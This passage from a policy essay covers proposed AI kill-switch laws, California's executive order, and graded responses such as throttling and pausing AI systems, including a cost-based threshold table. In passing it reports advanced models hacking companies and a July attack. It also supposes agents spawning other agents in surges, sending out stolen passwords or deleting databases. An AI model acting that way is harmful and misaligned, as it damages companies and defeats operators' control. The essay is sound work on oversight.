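Congress had not passed the AI Kill Switch Act by early December 2026. Ted Lieu, one of its two sponsors, said in August that it had to pass in 2026 because advanced models were already hacking other companies (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026). In mid-September it was still in committee. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

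Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would leave companies in control of the switch. That would avoid political misuse but not the poor incentives that Vermeer describes. Stan reports that Senator Rand Paul blocked the bill in September. Feldgoise and colleagues also list S. 5417 in the Senate and a House bill from Representative Kean, neither of which is law, among recent proposals to require kill switches.

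California has gone further, but only in its preparations. On 18 September Governor Newsom signed an executive order directing state officials to advance a kill switch for the most advanced models and to check regularly that it works. Regular checks might have revealed the fault that kept OpenAI's training run going on 20 September. Newsom's November recommendations name no threshold and will have to wait until at least January for legislation.

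The SAFE AI Act, still a draft in December, would have government evaluators test models before anyone used them. This could prevent some emergencies that the AI Kill Switch Act would address only afterwards. Most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would start after an 18-month delay, so it would not help with an emergency in 2027.

### Slowing down before stopping

Throttling means limiting how fast an AI system can work, for example by allowing fewer requests a minute or giving it fewer chips. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu describes a graded response, from an initial slowdown to a full shutdown. The bill also lists disabling one ability and moving an operation to a backup system or an earlier version of the model.

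A slowdown gives an operator more time to respond. If the operator cuts an agent's speed to a tenth, the agent can do only three minutes' worth of its normal activity during a 30-minute investigation. When agents start other agents in a surge, blocking enough of the launches can end the surge.

Because throttling is cheaper than a pause, it is justified on weaker evidence. Suppose again that a pause costs $1 million if it is needless and prevents a $500 million loss if it is not. A slowdown costs $100,000, since most customers only wait longer, and prevents $400 million. The probability p that the alarm is real then determines the best response:

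| Probability that the alarm is real | Best response |
|---|---|
| Below 0.025% | Do nothing |
| 0.025% to 0.9% | Throttle |
| Above 0.9% | Pause |

A rule can also combine different links between alarm and pause by applying them in sequence. Software could throttle an activity immediately, then pause it after 30 minutes if nobody has cleared the alarm. An official would need to act only to extend the pause or widen it to other systems.

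Restarting can be gradual too. After the July attack, OpenAI paused research runs of its most advanced models if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It fairly quickly restored a more limited way to run code, then reviewed each type of work separately before letting it resume. In mid-August, many jobs involving Astra were still waiting to move to more secure systems.

Throttling works badly when the harm does not depend on speed. An agent needs only one request to send out a stolen password or delete a database. To prevent such actions, an operator would have to block them completely, even on weak evidence, but could let the agent continue its other work.
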